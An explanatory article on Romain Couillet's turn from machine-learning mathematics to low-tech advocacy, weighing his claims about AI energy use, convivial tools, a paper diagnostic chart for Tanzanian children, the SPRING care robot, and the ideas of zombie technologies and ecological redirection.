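# Romain Couillet's low-tech advocacy and research programme at Université Grenoble Alpes

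## Who is Romain Couillet, and what does he mean by low-tech?

Romain Couillet is a French mathematician and professor at Université Grenoble Alpes who became known for his work on the mathematics of machine learning. In 2021 he decided to move into low-tech, by which he means techniques that people choose because they are useful, durable, repairable and accessible, and use little energy and few materials. He still works in a computer science laboratory, but in much of his writing since then he attacks the work such laboratories do.

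Couillet began his career in telecoms, developing algorithms for the 4G standard LTE-Advanced at the mobile-phone chip maker ST-Ericsson from 2007 to 2010 while preparing a doctorate at the engineering school Supélec. He spent the next decade at the school, which became CentraleSupélec after a merger, and was made full professor in 2016. He specialised in random matrix theory, the study of very large tables of random numbers. The overall behaviour of these tables is so regular that researchers can predict how well an algorithm will work on data with thousands of variables. For this work he received the Bronze Medal of the CNRS, France's national research centre, and a young researcher award from the engineers' association IEEE in 2013. He won the Glavieux prize in October 2021, after moving to Grenoble. According to the biography he keeps on his laboratory's website, he took a chair called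 "LargeDATA" at the city's AI institute, MIAI, in June 2019, and a professorship in "AI and society" in September 2021.

In that biography he writes that he decided in 2021 "to stop working in applied mathematics" and to prepare research and teaching for a post-industrial era. He names three subjects: education for the Anthropocene (the age in which human activity dominates the state of the planet), low-tech, and the "ecology of dismantlement", which concerns how to take apart industrial systems that a society can no longer keep running. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, also lists ecopsychology, the study of people's emotional ties to the natural world. In the profile, he plans to redesign research in applied mathematics and computer science, with no mention of stopping. His papers from 2021 fit this milder account, but what he wrote in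 2026 fits the biography.

### Why he changed course

The reasons he published at the time were mostly arithmetic. *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?* (2021), written with Amblard and Trystram, compares two rates. The digital sector's carbon footprint was growing by 6 to 9% a year, while keeping warming below 2°C required total emissions to fall by 5 to 7% a year. At those rates, the digital footprint would double in 8 to 12 years, while total emissions would have to halve in 10 to 14. AI was growing faster still. The paper cites a doubling of the computation used for training every 3.4 months but wrongly gives this as 200% growth a year. The error weakens its case, because doubling every 3.4 months means more than an elevenfold increase each year.

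Couillet considered whether better mathematics, including his own speciality, could reduce the resources AI uses. In *Random matrices could steer the dangerous path taken by AI*, a seminar talk given the month he received the Glavieux prize, Couillet (2021) proposed that random matrix methods could help AI take part in economic degrowth (a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries). He then called such remedies temporary, given "the imminence of collapse", and asked for much more drastic changes in research and industry.

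Couillet's argument depends heavily on the prospect of collapse, which he mostly takes as given. In the slides of his talk *AI faces planetary limits*, he relies on World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. In its business-as-usual run, non-renewable resources become scarcer and costlier to extract, which reduces the production of goods, then of food, and finally the population. The modellers offered such runs as scenarios and did not claim to forecast dates. Someone who accepts the emissions calculations but doubts that collapse is near could reasonably accept only the first half of his seminar and keep making AI more efficient.

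Couillet also makes a more personal argument, through other people's experiences. He and his two co-authors write that many AI researchers admit to cognitive dissonance, because their daily work has lost its meaning and makes the ecological situation worse. They also cite Alexandre Grothendieck, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, who gave up scientific research in the 1970s because he thought it empty and dangerous.

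His position has hardened since. *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg* (Couillet, Trystram and Ménissier, 2022) still presented its case as an open reflection on the good and bad sides of AI, and suggested a drastic change in how the field works. In late 2025 Couillet titled a newspaper column *Le cancer de l’intelligence artificielle* and mocked the care-home robots and other health projects that he associates with MIAI, the institute that had given him his chair. By June 2026 he wanted society to close semiconductor factories and data centres outright, as he wrote in *Lisez la thèse !*, a defence of a doctoral student whose thesis examination the university had blocked. By his own account, in a column from early 2026 titled *Éléphants numériques et tours d’ivoire*, the management of Inria, the national institute for digital research, had him excluded from his Inria-linked team after he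 accused it in the Grenoble newspaper *Le Postillon* of greenwashing. He now describes himself as a free electron in the laboratory.

### Where the idea of low-tech comes from

French advocates of low-tech owe much of their vocabulary to the engineer Philippe Bihouix. Couillet and his co-authors cite his 2014 book, *L'Âge des low tech*, when they introduce the term. Bihouix's argument starts with metals. Mining companies dug the richest ores first, so each further tonne takes more energy to extract, but supplying that energy with wind turbines, solar panels and batteries takes large amounts of metal. Recycling only partly helps, because manufacturers use small quantities of many metals in alloys, chips and pigments, and nobody can separate them at a reasonable cost. Bihouix concludes that rich countries should first ask which needs are worth meeting and then make things that last, because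 more advanced machines will not solve the problem.

The Low-tech Lab, a French association that tries out devices such as solar heaters and publishes free instructions for building them, uses three criteria to define low-tech. A low-tech must be useful, meeting a real need such as food, water, heat or shelter. It must be accessible, so that people can afford it, understand it and ideally build or repair it near home. It must also be durable, in both its lifetime and its ecological footprint. ADEME, the state agency for the ecological transition, surveyed the field in a 2022 report and treated low-tech as a way of designing a product, a service or a whole system. The designer questions the need, strips out technical complexity, lengthens the object's life and keeps the result within most people's reach.

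A technology can be old or cheap without meeting these criteria. A disposable razor is cheap but does not last. An old oil boiler may have run for forty years and a village mechanic may be able to fix it, but it burns oil. One of Couillet's own examples of low-tech is the solar-powered website of *Low-Tech Magazine*, which dates from 2018. It runs on a small server with a solar panel and a battery, which suffice because its pages are light. By design, the site goes offline when bad weather lasts too long, and readers can wait until it returns.

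Couillet and colleagues make the same distinction. They reject the idea that low-techs are forgotten techniques or something for poor countries, though they grant that the movement borrows from both the past and the global South. They look for the greatest possible conviviality and resilience, in tools that people set up locally and share widely. By resilience they mean a society's ability to bear a marked decline in energy from fuels. On his slides, Couillet adds that low-tech moves work from "thermal" to "metabolic" energy, from engines to muscles. He asks for more than the Low-tech Lab or ADEME do. A well-insulated house with a simple, repairable heat pump could fit ADEME's approach well in a country whose grid and factories keep running, but Couillet is choosing tools for a time when they may not.

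### Illich's convivial tool

"Conviviality" comes from Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic who published *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973. For Illich a tool is anything people design to get something done, so a school or a hospital counts as much as a hammer. In the French edition, the one Couillet cites in 2021, Illich asks that a tool be efficient without eroding personal autonomy, that it create neither slaves nor masters, and that it widen a person's range of action. Couillet condenses this into three tests:

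1. The tool extends what its user can do.
2. It remains a means and does not become a need.
3. It does not create unequal access.

The third test is narrower than Illich's "neither slaves nor masters", since a tool that everyone can get may still harm people who live near it. Couillet and his co-authors address this in the 2021 paper by ruling out any technology, such as the car, that helps one community while damaging the living space of another.

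Failing the second test on a large scale produces what Illich called a radical monopoly. His example was Los Angeles, where the city has spread out around the car, so shops and jobs are beyond walking distance and residents who would prefer to walk no longer can. Competition between car makers doesn't solve this problem, as it would if one firm sold all the cars.

Couillet and his two co-authors apply the idea to their own profession. Following Illich, they argue that research takes over know-how that used to be common, divides it into specialities and places each under the control of a small elite. This excludes the self-taught, in medicine even by law. Illich's example was advanced surgery for a few at the expense of basic hygiene and care that everyone could learn. Their own example, about sugary and starchy diets, is weaker because it relies on the journalist Gary Taubes, whose account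 of carbohydrates and disease many nutrition scientists dispute. Couillet returns to the complaint about experts in *Science sans Bon Sens n’est que mort assurée*, an essay from the time of the dispute over his student's thesis. There he objects that science made its "instruments of death" without consulting the public, who have no say unless they hold a doctorate.

Couillet and his co-authors themselves raise the obvious objection that specialised research has saved a great many people from diseases that used to kill them, and they accept that it has. They answer that conviviality implies a threshold beyond which a tool starts to do more harm than good, and that this threshold depends on circumstances. A tool can be acceptable where resources are plentiful and its impact is small, but unacceptable elsewhere or later. This position is more reasonable than a flat rejection of science. It also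 means that nobody can judge a tool without considering the circumstances, and that people who disagree about how scarce energy will become will also disagree about which research to keep.

### The bicycle and the car

Couillet applies the three tests to the bicycle, Illich's favourite convivial tool, and to the car. Both pass the first because they extend the distance a person can cover. On the second, a bicycle needs no outside energy, its owner can repair it, and the rider can walk if it breaks down, whereas a driver depends on oil and can only go where there are roads. On the third, a bicycle costs little and almost anyone can have one, whereas a car is expensive and damages the planet for people who do not own one. Couillet puts energy use at 2 kWh per 100 passenger-kilometres for the bicycle and 80 kWh for the car.

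He gives no source for either figure, but both are easy to reproduce. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h on flat ground puts roughly 100 watts into the pedals, or 0.5 kWh over the five hours it takes to ride 100 km. Muscles turn about a quarter of the energy in food into motion, so the cyclist needs about 2 kWh of food energy, or some 1,700 kilocalories. Couillet's figure is therefore right if it refers to the energy in the cyclist's food.

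Couillet's figure of 80 kWh for the car needs more care. A litre of petrol holds about 9 kWh, so 80 kWh equals nearly nine litres per 100 km. The physicist David MacKay used the same figure for the average British car in *Sustainable Energy – Without the Hot Air* (2008), but for a car carrying only its driver. Couillet counts energy per passenger-kilometre, so a second person halves the number. A car that burns 6.5 litres per 100 km and carries 1.5 people on average uses 39 kWh per 100 passenger-kilometres. An electric car carrying only its driver uses 18 kWh from its battery over the same distance, before losses at the power station. Couillet's ratio of forty to one thus falls to about twenty to one for a modest petrol car and nine to one for an electric one.

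Producing the cyclist's food also takes energy. If farming, processing and transport use five units of fuel for each unit of energy in the food, the cyclist's 2 kWh of meals required another 10 kWh, and an electric car full of passengers begins to look competitive. This count leaves out the making of the vehicles and roads, which would favour the bicycle. So 80 kWh is a high figure for a car, and the gap between car and bicycle depends heavily on what one counts.

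Couillet's case against the car mostly holds despite this, because energy was only part of it. An electric car with four people in it still needs a battery, a charging network and a road. Its owner can rarely fix it, and cities that grew up around petrol cars are still just as hard to cross on foot.

### How simple is a simple object?

A bicycle needs ball bearings, a hardened steel chain and vulcanised rubber tyres, none of which a village workshop makes. The solar-powered website needs a processor, a solar panel and a battery, and its readers need a computer and a telecoms network. Hardly anything is low-tech if the term means independent of complex industry, but nearly everything is if it only means less complex than something else. Under the second definition, anyone could use the word to sell a product.

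Couillet has encountered the second problem himself. His column *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l’INRIA*, very probably the reason he lost his place in the team, describes a winning entry in an Inria innovation contest, a phone app that offers "lowtech" tips for keeping a home cool. One tip advises users whose windows are in the sun to close their shutters. The shutters are low-tech by any definition, but the app puts a smartphone between them and the resident, which is a step backwards on Illich's second test.

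Advocates answer the purity objection by comparing technologies with their alternatives. ADEME's approach starts from a need and looks for the least complex way of meeting it well, so a bicycle qualifies if it compares well with a car, even though it is made industrially. Illich had gone further in *Energy and Equity* (1974), noting that the same ball bearing made both vehicles possible. He accepted the industry that produced it and cared about which vehicle a society then built itself around. Couillet and his co-authors likewise accept that people may use high-tech tools to develop low-tech ones, such as a paper chart for diagnosing sick children in Tanzania that grew out of a learning algorithm. They admit that the limit is hard to define and that it is used as an alibi for "green growth".

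Comparison settles most everyday cases but helps less with the long run, where the same three researchers set a stricter standard, that societies be low-tech throughout and able to regenerate themselves. A bicycle meets that standard only while someone still makes bearings and tyres. The solar-powered website is a harder case, and Couillet's later views make it harder still. He now calls for semiconductor factories to close, and if they did, the site could run only until salvaged parts ran out.

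## What does he want AI research to become?

In 2021 Couillet wanted AI researchers to give up deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data. He wanted them to work instead on simple methods whose results people could eventually use without a computer. He set out this programme in a short paper with two Grenoble colleagues, Pierre-Olivier Amblard, who works on signal processing, and Denis Trystram, a specialist in parallel computing. In the subtitle, they asked whether all AI research should stop immediately. They answered no, but by late 2025 Couillet was much closer to thinking it should.

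### The argument of 2021

Couillet and two colleagues started from a digital footprint growing by 6 to 9% a year and total emissions that had to fall by 5 to 7%, then asked what benefits AI offered. The biggest uses they could identify were message filtering, advertising and surveillance. Environmental uses such as wildlife counts existed, but mostly as by-products of tools that industry had paid for, and they doubted that these uses could make up for the damage done in building the tools. They knew of no study that showed a net benefit from plans to run farms, homes and cities with sensors, 5G and AI.

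Training one of the most advanced neural networks of 2020 took 1.3 million kWh and emitted about 500 tonnes of CO2. Halving a network's error rate took about 500 times as much computation, which they interpreted as a sign that progress was saturating. They added that neural networks did well only in limited areas (vision, some language tasks, games) and used far more energy than a brain, which runs on a fifth of the 2 to 5 kWh a person eats in a day.

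They concluded that it was hard to justify more expert work on deep networks or the specialised chips that run them. They would keep already trained networks that run on light hardware, and older theory such as Claude Shannon's mathematics of information, which lets engineers store and send data with close to the least possible energy. New research would move to simpler methods, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions, and logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted measurements to give a probability. Their list also includes support vector machines, which draw the widest possible boundary between two groups, and echo-state networks, whose internal connections stay random so that only the last layer needs fitting. Couillet had already analysed both of these with random matrices, so the programme was closer to his earlier research than it may seem.

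These methods need little data and an ordinary laptop, and mathematicians understand them well. People would use the computer to see how a system behaves, learn the pattern, and act on it themselves, until they no longer needed the computer.

In *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg*, published in a signal processing magazine in September 2022, Couillet, Trystram and the philosopher Thierry Ménissier explain why researchers do not simply switch. They argue that deep learning has gained what Illich called a radical monopoly, in this case over science. Ready-made software such as TensorFlow let engineers use neural networks as black boxes. Funding calls, conferences and job offers followed, crowding out most of the alternatives.

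This describes money and careers better than it describes the methods. A statistician who wants to fit a decision tree can do so, unlike someone in Los Angeles who wants to walk to work. But the statistician may struggle to get a grant for it, and a lack of funding can prevent a doctoral student from doing the work at all.

### How the numbers have held up

Training computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. This rate is more alarming than the paper's mistaken 200%, but less believable as a forecast. OpenAI measured it in 2018 from the largest training runs of the previous six years. If it had continued for six years from the 1.3 million kWh of 2020, with no gain in efficiency, a single training run would now use about 3,000 TWh (3 trillion kWh), six times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Instead, growth slowed to four- or fivefold a year, according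 to the research group Epoch AI, and chips improved.

The 500-tonne figure depends on where the computers are. For 1.3 million kWh, it implies 385 grams per kWh, which is plausible for an American grid. On French electricity, at around 50 grams per kWh, the same run would emit about 65 tonnes. The paper uses French electricity prices but calculates emissions as if the power came from a foreign grid. It also compares the 500 tonnes to the life cycle of three SUVs, which understates the emissions. Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that an average American car emits 57 tonnes over its life, including fuel, so 500 tonnes is closer to nine cars.

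The saturation argument has a bigger problem. The paper's own figures imply that halving the error rate takes 500 times as much computation (strictly 512, or nine doublings). At one doubling every 3.4 months, the error rate would keep halving every two and a half years for as long as someone paid. Without better efficiency, the first halving would raise the energy used by a training run from 1.3 million kWh to about 670 million, and the second would raise it to 340 billion, three quarters of the electricity France uses in a year. So the authors had good reason to expect trouble, but only if nobody found a more efficient way to reduce errors.

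Researchers did find more efficient methods, and the predicted saturation did not happen. AI also broadened, and general-purpose models now write software, prove new theorems and answer questions on almost any subject. The early 2026 column *Le grand remplacement des profs* describes how nearly all of Couillet's students deserted his course because ChatGPT could answer everything in seconds.

The 2021 paper holds up much better on energy. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so this means growth of nearly 16% a year. The paper's 6 to 9% referred to carbon and covered the whole digital sector, including phones and networks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the part of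 the sector that worried Couillet most is growing at about twice the rate he started from.

AI's electricity use is growing even as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Prices also cover chips and profits, but when they fall this fast, the energy used per answer must be falling too, or sellers would soon lose money on electricity alone. Some of the growth in electricity use comes from new abilities, and some looks like a rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. On his slides, Couillet lists "more efficiency" as one possible response to planetary limits and labels it a "fateful illusion", and the electricity figures support him on this point.

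They do not show whether AI has to shrink. Suppose digital technology causes 4% of emissions and its emissions grow by 8% a year, while total emissions have to halve in ten years. Digital emissions would reach nearly 9% of today's total, and all other emissions would have to fall by 57% instead of 50%. That is a real burden, but a society could choose to accept it if it thought the digital technology was worth having.

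In 2021, giving up deep learning seemed a small sacrifice, because the field seemed about to stall and could do little outside a few tasks. Anyone who asks for the same sacrifice now has to tell many people to stop using something they find useful, and show that its harm outweighs its usefulness. Couillet and his co-authors called AI's net environmental benefit strongly negative, but they never tallied the benefits and harms.

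### A decision tree for sick children

Couillet and colleagues took their best example of the AI they wanted from the work of Valérie d'Acremont, a doctor and researcher in Switzerland who works with Tanzanian colleagues on tools for treating sick children. Citing a talk she gave in 2021, they report that her team tried a range of learning algorithms on data from local clinics and kept the one that was easiest to explain. Neural networks did no better, and their answers were too hard to explain. The team then turned the chosen algorithm into a handwritten decision tree for places without health professionals or electricity.

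Couillet tells the story in stages in his slides. At first there are very sick children, no qualified doctor and high mortality. A decision tree on a tablet lowers mortality, but the tablet is useless without power and contains rare metals "extracted from mines by other children". The paper version keeps mortality low, needs no energy and is more intuitive. He rates deep learning, the tablet and paper from 0 to 100 on performance, robustness and repairability, environmental effects, the availability of resources, access for society at large, the user's independence from the tool and the user's "power of action".

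Of the criteria on the chart, only performance concerns whether the child gets the right treatment. A tool could therefore make up for worse diagnoses by being easy to repair, which few parents would accept. Couillet's example avoids this dilemma only because he assumes that mortality is as low with paper as with the tablet.

The team's earlier tool, ALMANACH, existed both on paper and as a phone app. Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues compared both versions with usual care in 2017, among 504 children at nine Tanzanian health facilities. According to the review *Behavioural interventions to address rational use of antibiotics in outpatient settings*, the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions was 70% under usual care, 26% with paper and 25% with the phone. The trial was small, but it is some evidence that a paper tool can work about as well as an app, which is the kind of result Couillet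 needs.

The origin of ALMANACH supports his argument less well. *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission* describes how its designers revised and extended the World Health Organization's charts for childhood illness, keeping the structure simple enough for health workers to follow by eye. It is a good low-tech tool, but doctors designed it from older low-tech tools without needing a learning algorithm.

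The team's later tools used more equipment. The next one, e-POCT, was an electronic algorithm that also used rapid blood tests and an oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Its successor, ePOCT+, ran on an Android tablet, according to the review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), with D'Acremont as senior author, tested ePOCT+ at 40 Tanzanian health facilities, randomly assigning half to receive it. The trial covered more than 44,000 consultations with children under 15. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first consultations with the tool and in 70.1% without it. A week later, 3.7% of the children seen with the tool and 3.8% of those seen without it had failed to improve or had gone into hospital unexpectedly.

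This is an impressive result, since needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, but it differs from the one on Couillet's slides. Nine children died within the week in the ePOCT+ group and eleven in the other group, out of about 14,400 in each, so the trial provides no evidence that the tool lowered mortality. Health workers were also present throughout, and electricity was available most of the time.

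Findings from the ePOCT+ facilities support Couillet's worry about fragile equipment. Tan and colleagues recorded power cuts there on 6.1% of working days and computer problems on 7.3%, and staff treated nearly a quarter of the enrolled children without the tool. A sheet of paper would have kept working, but it could not have replaced the blood tests, the oximeter or the mentoring, in which staff saw how their prescribing compared with that of other facilities. The researchers think the package worked because it combined all of these.

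D'Acremont may have described a different tree in her talk, but none of these trials tested a paper tree derived from machine learning. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* describes a later trial in 32 Rwandan health centres, for which the team again used a digital application.

The 2021 paper warns that designing low-tech with high-tech tools can become an alibi for green growth. That warning applies here, because a laboratory can always promise that its model will one day lead to something simple. One safeguard is to ask whether the computer is still in use after the design is finished. In Tanzania it is, and one reason is that diseases change. ALMANACH itself was a response to declining malaria, which had made the older charts less suitable. If each new chart needs fresh data and more computing, someone has to keep the computers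 running.

### The "cancer" column and the care robot

By late 2025 Couillet was no longer proposing a better kind of AI, at least in the press. *Le cancer de l’intelligence artificielle*, part of a newspaper series whose title refers to a "connected handlebar", calls AI a cancer that is spreading into health care. It advises readers to kick any robot that greets them at the hospital and to yell at ChatGPT to shut up. The column is unsigned, and its introduction mentions only "our mathematician", but Couillet keeps it on his own web pages under a file name that points to *Le Postillon*. He is very likely the author and *Le Postillon* the newspaper, but neither is certain, and a doctoral student wrote at least one other instalment, *Pour une IA pas(t)éthique*.

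Some of his anger comes from his teaching. One doctoral student wanted to do environmental research, lost the promised grant and ended up with military funding to work on stealthy combat drones. Another wanted to work in health, found that only AI projects got funding, and told him "I work with AI but I hate it!" Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how the monopoly described in the 2022 article can affect students.

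His main target is SPRING, a project led by Inria in Grenoble that developed a talking humanoid robot for the care of older people. The 1.65 m tall robot, called ARI, greeted patients at the Broca day hospital in Paris, explained their appointments, gave directions and helped distract them while they waited. Couillet puts the cost at €8.3 million, close to the budget of €8,360,385 given in *SPRING*, a page from the Czech partner, CIIRC CTU. He presents the project as one of the follies of MIAI, the Grenoble AI institute, but the European Union paid for all of it and the money went to eight partners in six countries.

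Couillet quotes an evaluation that mentions frustrating conversations, irrelevant answers and patients who would rather talk to a human. The project's researchers published similar complaints, along with scores that he leaves out. Their final evaluation, *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025), covers three rounds of tests with 97 patients and companions. Acceptability rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30, and usability from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. Most of the gain in acceptability came in the second round, after the team gave the robot a large language model. Both final scores were below the usual thresholds for a marketable product, 25.81 and 72. One patient found the robot "a bit scary" and another preferred its answers to those of the receptionists. Couillet's claim that nobody wants the robot is therefore wrong, although everyone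 in the tests had volunteered, and people who dislike robots tend not to volunteer for such tests.

He also writes that the robot films absolutely everything to improve itself. It did record sound and images throughout each session, but Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, explain that the ethics approval restricted it to a closed side room, where it met only people who had signed a consent form. Patients were still uneasy about their data, and several wanted to know who would have access to it. Because of the restriction, the robot also never had to handle a crowded waiting room, although the project had set out to make that possible.

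Couillet is least fair about consent. The evaluation recommended solid procedures for informed consent, and he takes this to mean that scientists want to "manufacture" consent for something people reject. But informed consent gives patients the right to refuse. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report that in SPRING some patients declined the invitation and others withdrew when they first saw the robot, put off by its size or by ethical worries. His complaint better fits the recommendation to educate hospital staff about robots, which assumes that the robots will be introduced.

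Unlike his scathing column, the project's own report to the EU is positive. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare*, on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, lists 30 of 33 planned technology steps as complete, along with 115 published papers. Those figures measure what the researchers produced, but don't show whether patients were calmer or staff saved time.

The energy argument of 2021 hardly applies to this robot, whose conversation ran on a server with four gaming graphics cards. Couillet objects instead that it replaces human company and absorbs money that care needs. SPRING's budget would have paid about 200 care assistants for a year at roughly €40,000 each, although research funds are rarely redirected to hospital wages. One companion told Blavette and colleagues that the robot did the job, "but a good signpost could do it too". The researchers compared each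 version of the robot with the previous one, but never with a sign, a leaflet or another person at the reception desk.

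## What are zombie technologies, and what does he take from Halloy and Monnin?

One slide in Couillet's talk on AI and planetary limits has the heading "High-tech = 'zombie' technology". The term comes from José Halloy, a physicist at Université Paris Cité who co-founded the interdisciplinary energy laboratory LIED in 2013, according to Creative Destruction Lab's profile *Jose Halloy*. Halloy calls a technology a zombie if it has no long-term future but keeps spreading. The philosopher Alexandre Monnin also uses the term. With Emmanuel Bonnet and Diego Landivar, he started ecological redirection, a framework for deciding which activities to close and how. Couillet draws on both ideas, although Halloy wants far more technological research and Couillet would close much of what exists.

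### Dead, but still spreading

Halloy first used the term "zombie technologies" in public at a conference in Cerisy, Normandy, in June 2019. He had still not published a formal definition when he posted a short explanation on LinkedIn. Université de la Pluralité, a French foresight network, reprinted the post in *La ZombInc* in 2023. In it, he writes that modern technologies rely on a chemistry unlike that of living things and move materials one way, from the mine to the dump.

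In *Au-delà du low tech*, an April 2020 interview by Monnin with him and the anthropologist Nicolas Nova, he said that a sustainable technology should be able to last more than a century, and preferably for millennia. Over such periods, oil and metal ores are stocks that people use up, while sunlight and plant growth are flows that renew themselves.

In the usual short version of the distinction, a zombie technology uses finite resources, works for a short time and lasts a long time as waste, while a living technology uses renewable resources, works for a long time and leaves little waste. In his own explanations, Halloy concentrates on resources and says less about how long a device works.

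A smartphone fails on all three counts. It contains dozens of mined elements, including copper, cobalt, gold and indium. Many owners replace it after about three years, often because the battery has weakened or the maker has stopped updating the software. Its glass, plastic and metal can then sit in a dump for centuries. According to *A Protocol to Address Ecological Redirection for Digital Practices in Organizations* (Girard, Rio and Martin, 2025), which Couillet co-wrote, the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and only 22% of it was officially recorded as properly collected and recycled. The remaining 48 million tonnes amounts to about 6 kg per person.

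Nova used "zombie" in almost the opposite sense. He took it from "zombie media", the media scholars Garnet Hertz and Jussi Parikka's term for obsolete devices that people revive for new purposes. In his fieldwork he had met makers of electronic instruments who took the sound chips out of 1980s computers and combined them with modern parts. He thought such reuse would probably spread as materials for new devices became scarce. So Nova expected more zombies and Halloy wants fewer, but they mean different things by the word. Halloy would call a Commodore 64 a zombie from the day it left the factory, whereas Nova would call it one only once a musician had revived it.

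### Why Halloy wants to go beyond low-tech

Both men told Monnin that "low-tech" was too vague. Nova asked whether it was defined by the materials, the age of the components, the energy used or the lack of a network connection. Even for wood, which sounds virtuous, he wanted to know how much energy it takes to harvest and process, and what would happen if everyone used it.

Halloy objected by imagining a "flint crisis". If a large population across the planet lived with Neolithic techniques, it could run short of flint, which is finite, and making more blades from each stone would not necessarily prevent the shortage. Halloy compares the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan's curves of progress in stone cutting to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In both cases, he argues, greater efficiency can cause a rebound effect.

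This is a good argument against anyone who thinks techniques are sustainable because they are simple. It also reveals a weakness in the three criteria. A flint blade comes from a finite stock, goes blunt quickly and survives as waste for so long that archaeologists are still digging it up. It meets all three criteria for a zombie technology, yet a discarded flint harms almost nobody. The criteria leave out how many people use a technology and what its waste does to them, which matter at least as much.

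The objection mostly does not apply to Couillet, because he never defined low-tech by simplicity alone. He and his co-authors also wanted low-tech societies to be able to regenerate themselves, which is close to what Halloy asks for.

Halloy's alternative is living technologies, most of which nobody has invented yet. They would use little enough power to run on renewable energy, and their materials would return to the natural cycles of carbon, nitrogen and water. He distinguishes this from biomimicry, which copies a biological function in materials that may not fit those cycles, as Velcro copies the hooks of a burr in nylon. Halloy wants engineers to work with living things themselves. He names no product, but a reed bed that treats a village's waste water comes close. Plants and bacteria clean the water and gravity moves it, although the bed usually needs a plastic liner.

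*The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) uses a looser definition than the 2020 one. It contrasts zombie technologies with "life-compatible" ones, which use renewable energy at low power density and may contain abundant or recyclable materials as well as biological ones. A steel bicycle could plausibly qualify as life-compatible, but could hardly count as a living technology under the 2020 definition.

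Halloy and Couillet both complain that research serves short-term industrial aims. But Halloy says that humanity has never needed science and technology so much, and he wants a gigantic research effort. He dislikes "low-tech" partly because it encourages people to reject new techniques in advance. In his slides, Couillet also takes the living world as a guide, but mostly for ethics, while Halloy is more interested in its chemistry. Drawing on the anthropologist Philippe Descola and the philosopher Baptiste Morizot, Couillet asks people to become "diplomats" between species that depend on each other, such as wolves, sheep, dogs and their shepherds.

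The weakness of Halloy's position is that no living technology can yet replace a phone or a server, and any laboratory could describe its work as a step towards one. Still, he says that research on long-term sustainability is very marginal, so it is too early to conclude that it leads nowhere. Closing laboratories wholesale could prevent researchers from ever finding out whether it does.

### Ecological redirection

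Halloy explains why some technologies should be given up, and Monnin works on how the people who depend on them can do so. Monnin began as a philosopher of the web and was a researcher at Inria from 2014 to 2017, according to the SICT Doctoral School's page *Alexandre Monnin*. In May 2021 he, Bonnet and Landivar published *Héritage et Fermeture* ("inheritance and closure"). In their view, societies have inherited an industrial world that they can neither keep running nor simply abandon.

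This inheritance includes negative commons, such as waste, polluted soil and nuclear power stations. Nobody wants them, but a community has to manage them together, often long after the activity that produced them has ended. Solvent in the ground beneath a factory, for example, may need attention for decades after the factory closes.

People also have attachments to what they have inherited. Girard and colleagues define an attachment, "what we hold on to and what holds us", as a preference for, or a constraint to, meeting a need with a particular object. Someone may keep a smartphone because they enjoy taking photographs, or because their bank requires them to confirm payments in an app. The first person could decide to give up the phone, but the second needs the bank to change first. When enough banks, employers and public services make the same demand, the smartphone has what Illich called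 a radical monopoly. Some attachments are hard to find by asking people, because they notice them only when a shortage or breakdown threatens the attachment.

Renunciation means choosing democratically which attachments to undo. Planned closure is the practical work that follows. It takes engineers, lawyers, economists and sociologists, among others, because the aim is to stop the damage without cutting people off from what they need to live.

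Girard and colleagues list four disagreements with people who expect technology to solve the ecological crisis:

1. The crisis is not a problem with a solution. The Earth has entered a new state, which changes the conditions in which people and ecosystems live.
2. Societies need to change direction, and optimising what they already do will not achieve that.
3. Nobody should take for granted that technology can reduce environmental damage enough while the present model of society continues.
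4. Damage such as pollution is a condition of the activity that produces it, and not just a side effect.

The protection of the ozone layer is a counterexample to the fourth claim. Refrigerators used to rely on CFCs, gases that destroy ozone. In 1987 governments agreed to limit these gases, and later to phase them out. Manufacturers found substitutes, and people kept using refrigerators. A coal-fired power station, however, cannot burn coal without producing CO2. The claim therefore has to be checked for each activity.

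The third claim is safer because it is only a call for caution. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown, so some decoupling is possible. But that figure excludes emissions from making the goods Britain imports, and it doesn't cover metals or waste.

The insistence on democracy is awkward for Couillet. In a paper he co-authored, he accepts that not all activities should close and leaves the choice to the people concerned. Yet he calls for the outright closure of semiconductor factories and data centres, which settles the matter before the debate. He is free to argue for closure, but he also complains that scientists never consulted the public about their inventions, and the public should be consulted about dismantling them too.

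### What Couillet took from each of them

Couillet's debt to Monnin is well documented. The "ecology of dismantlement", one of the three subjects listed in Couillet's biography, is also the subtitle of *Héritage et Fermeture*, which came out in the year he changed direction. He is also the fourth and last author of the 2025 protocol, which applies the framework of Monnin, Bonnet and Landivar to organisations' digital tools.

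The link to Halloy is weaker. Couillet's slides use the word "zombie" without naming him or Monnin. A talk abstract on the website of Sony CSL, a Sony research laboratory, credits Monnin with the view that digital technology and AI are zombies, "alive today but in fact already dead", and makes dismantling them the priority for digital research. The abstract does not name the speaker, but the talk was probably Couillet's, because the abstract, like his slides, combines the loss of resilience, the Western idea of nature and the search for animist ties with other species. Monnin credited the term to Halloy in his own talk for the SICT Doctoral School, so Couillet may well have learned it from Halloy by way of Monnin.

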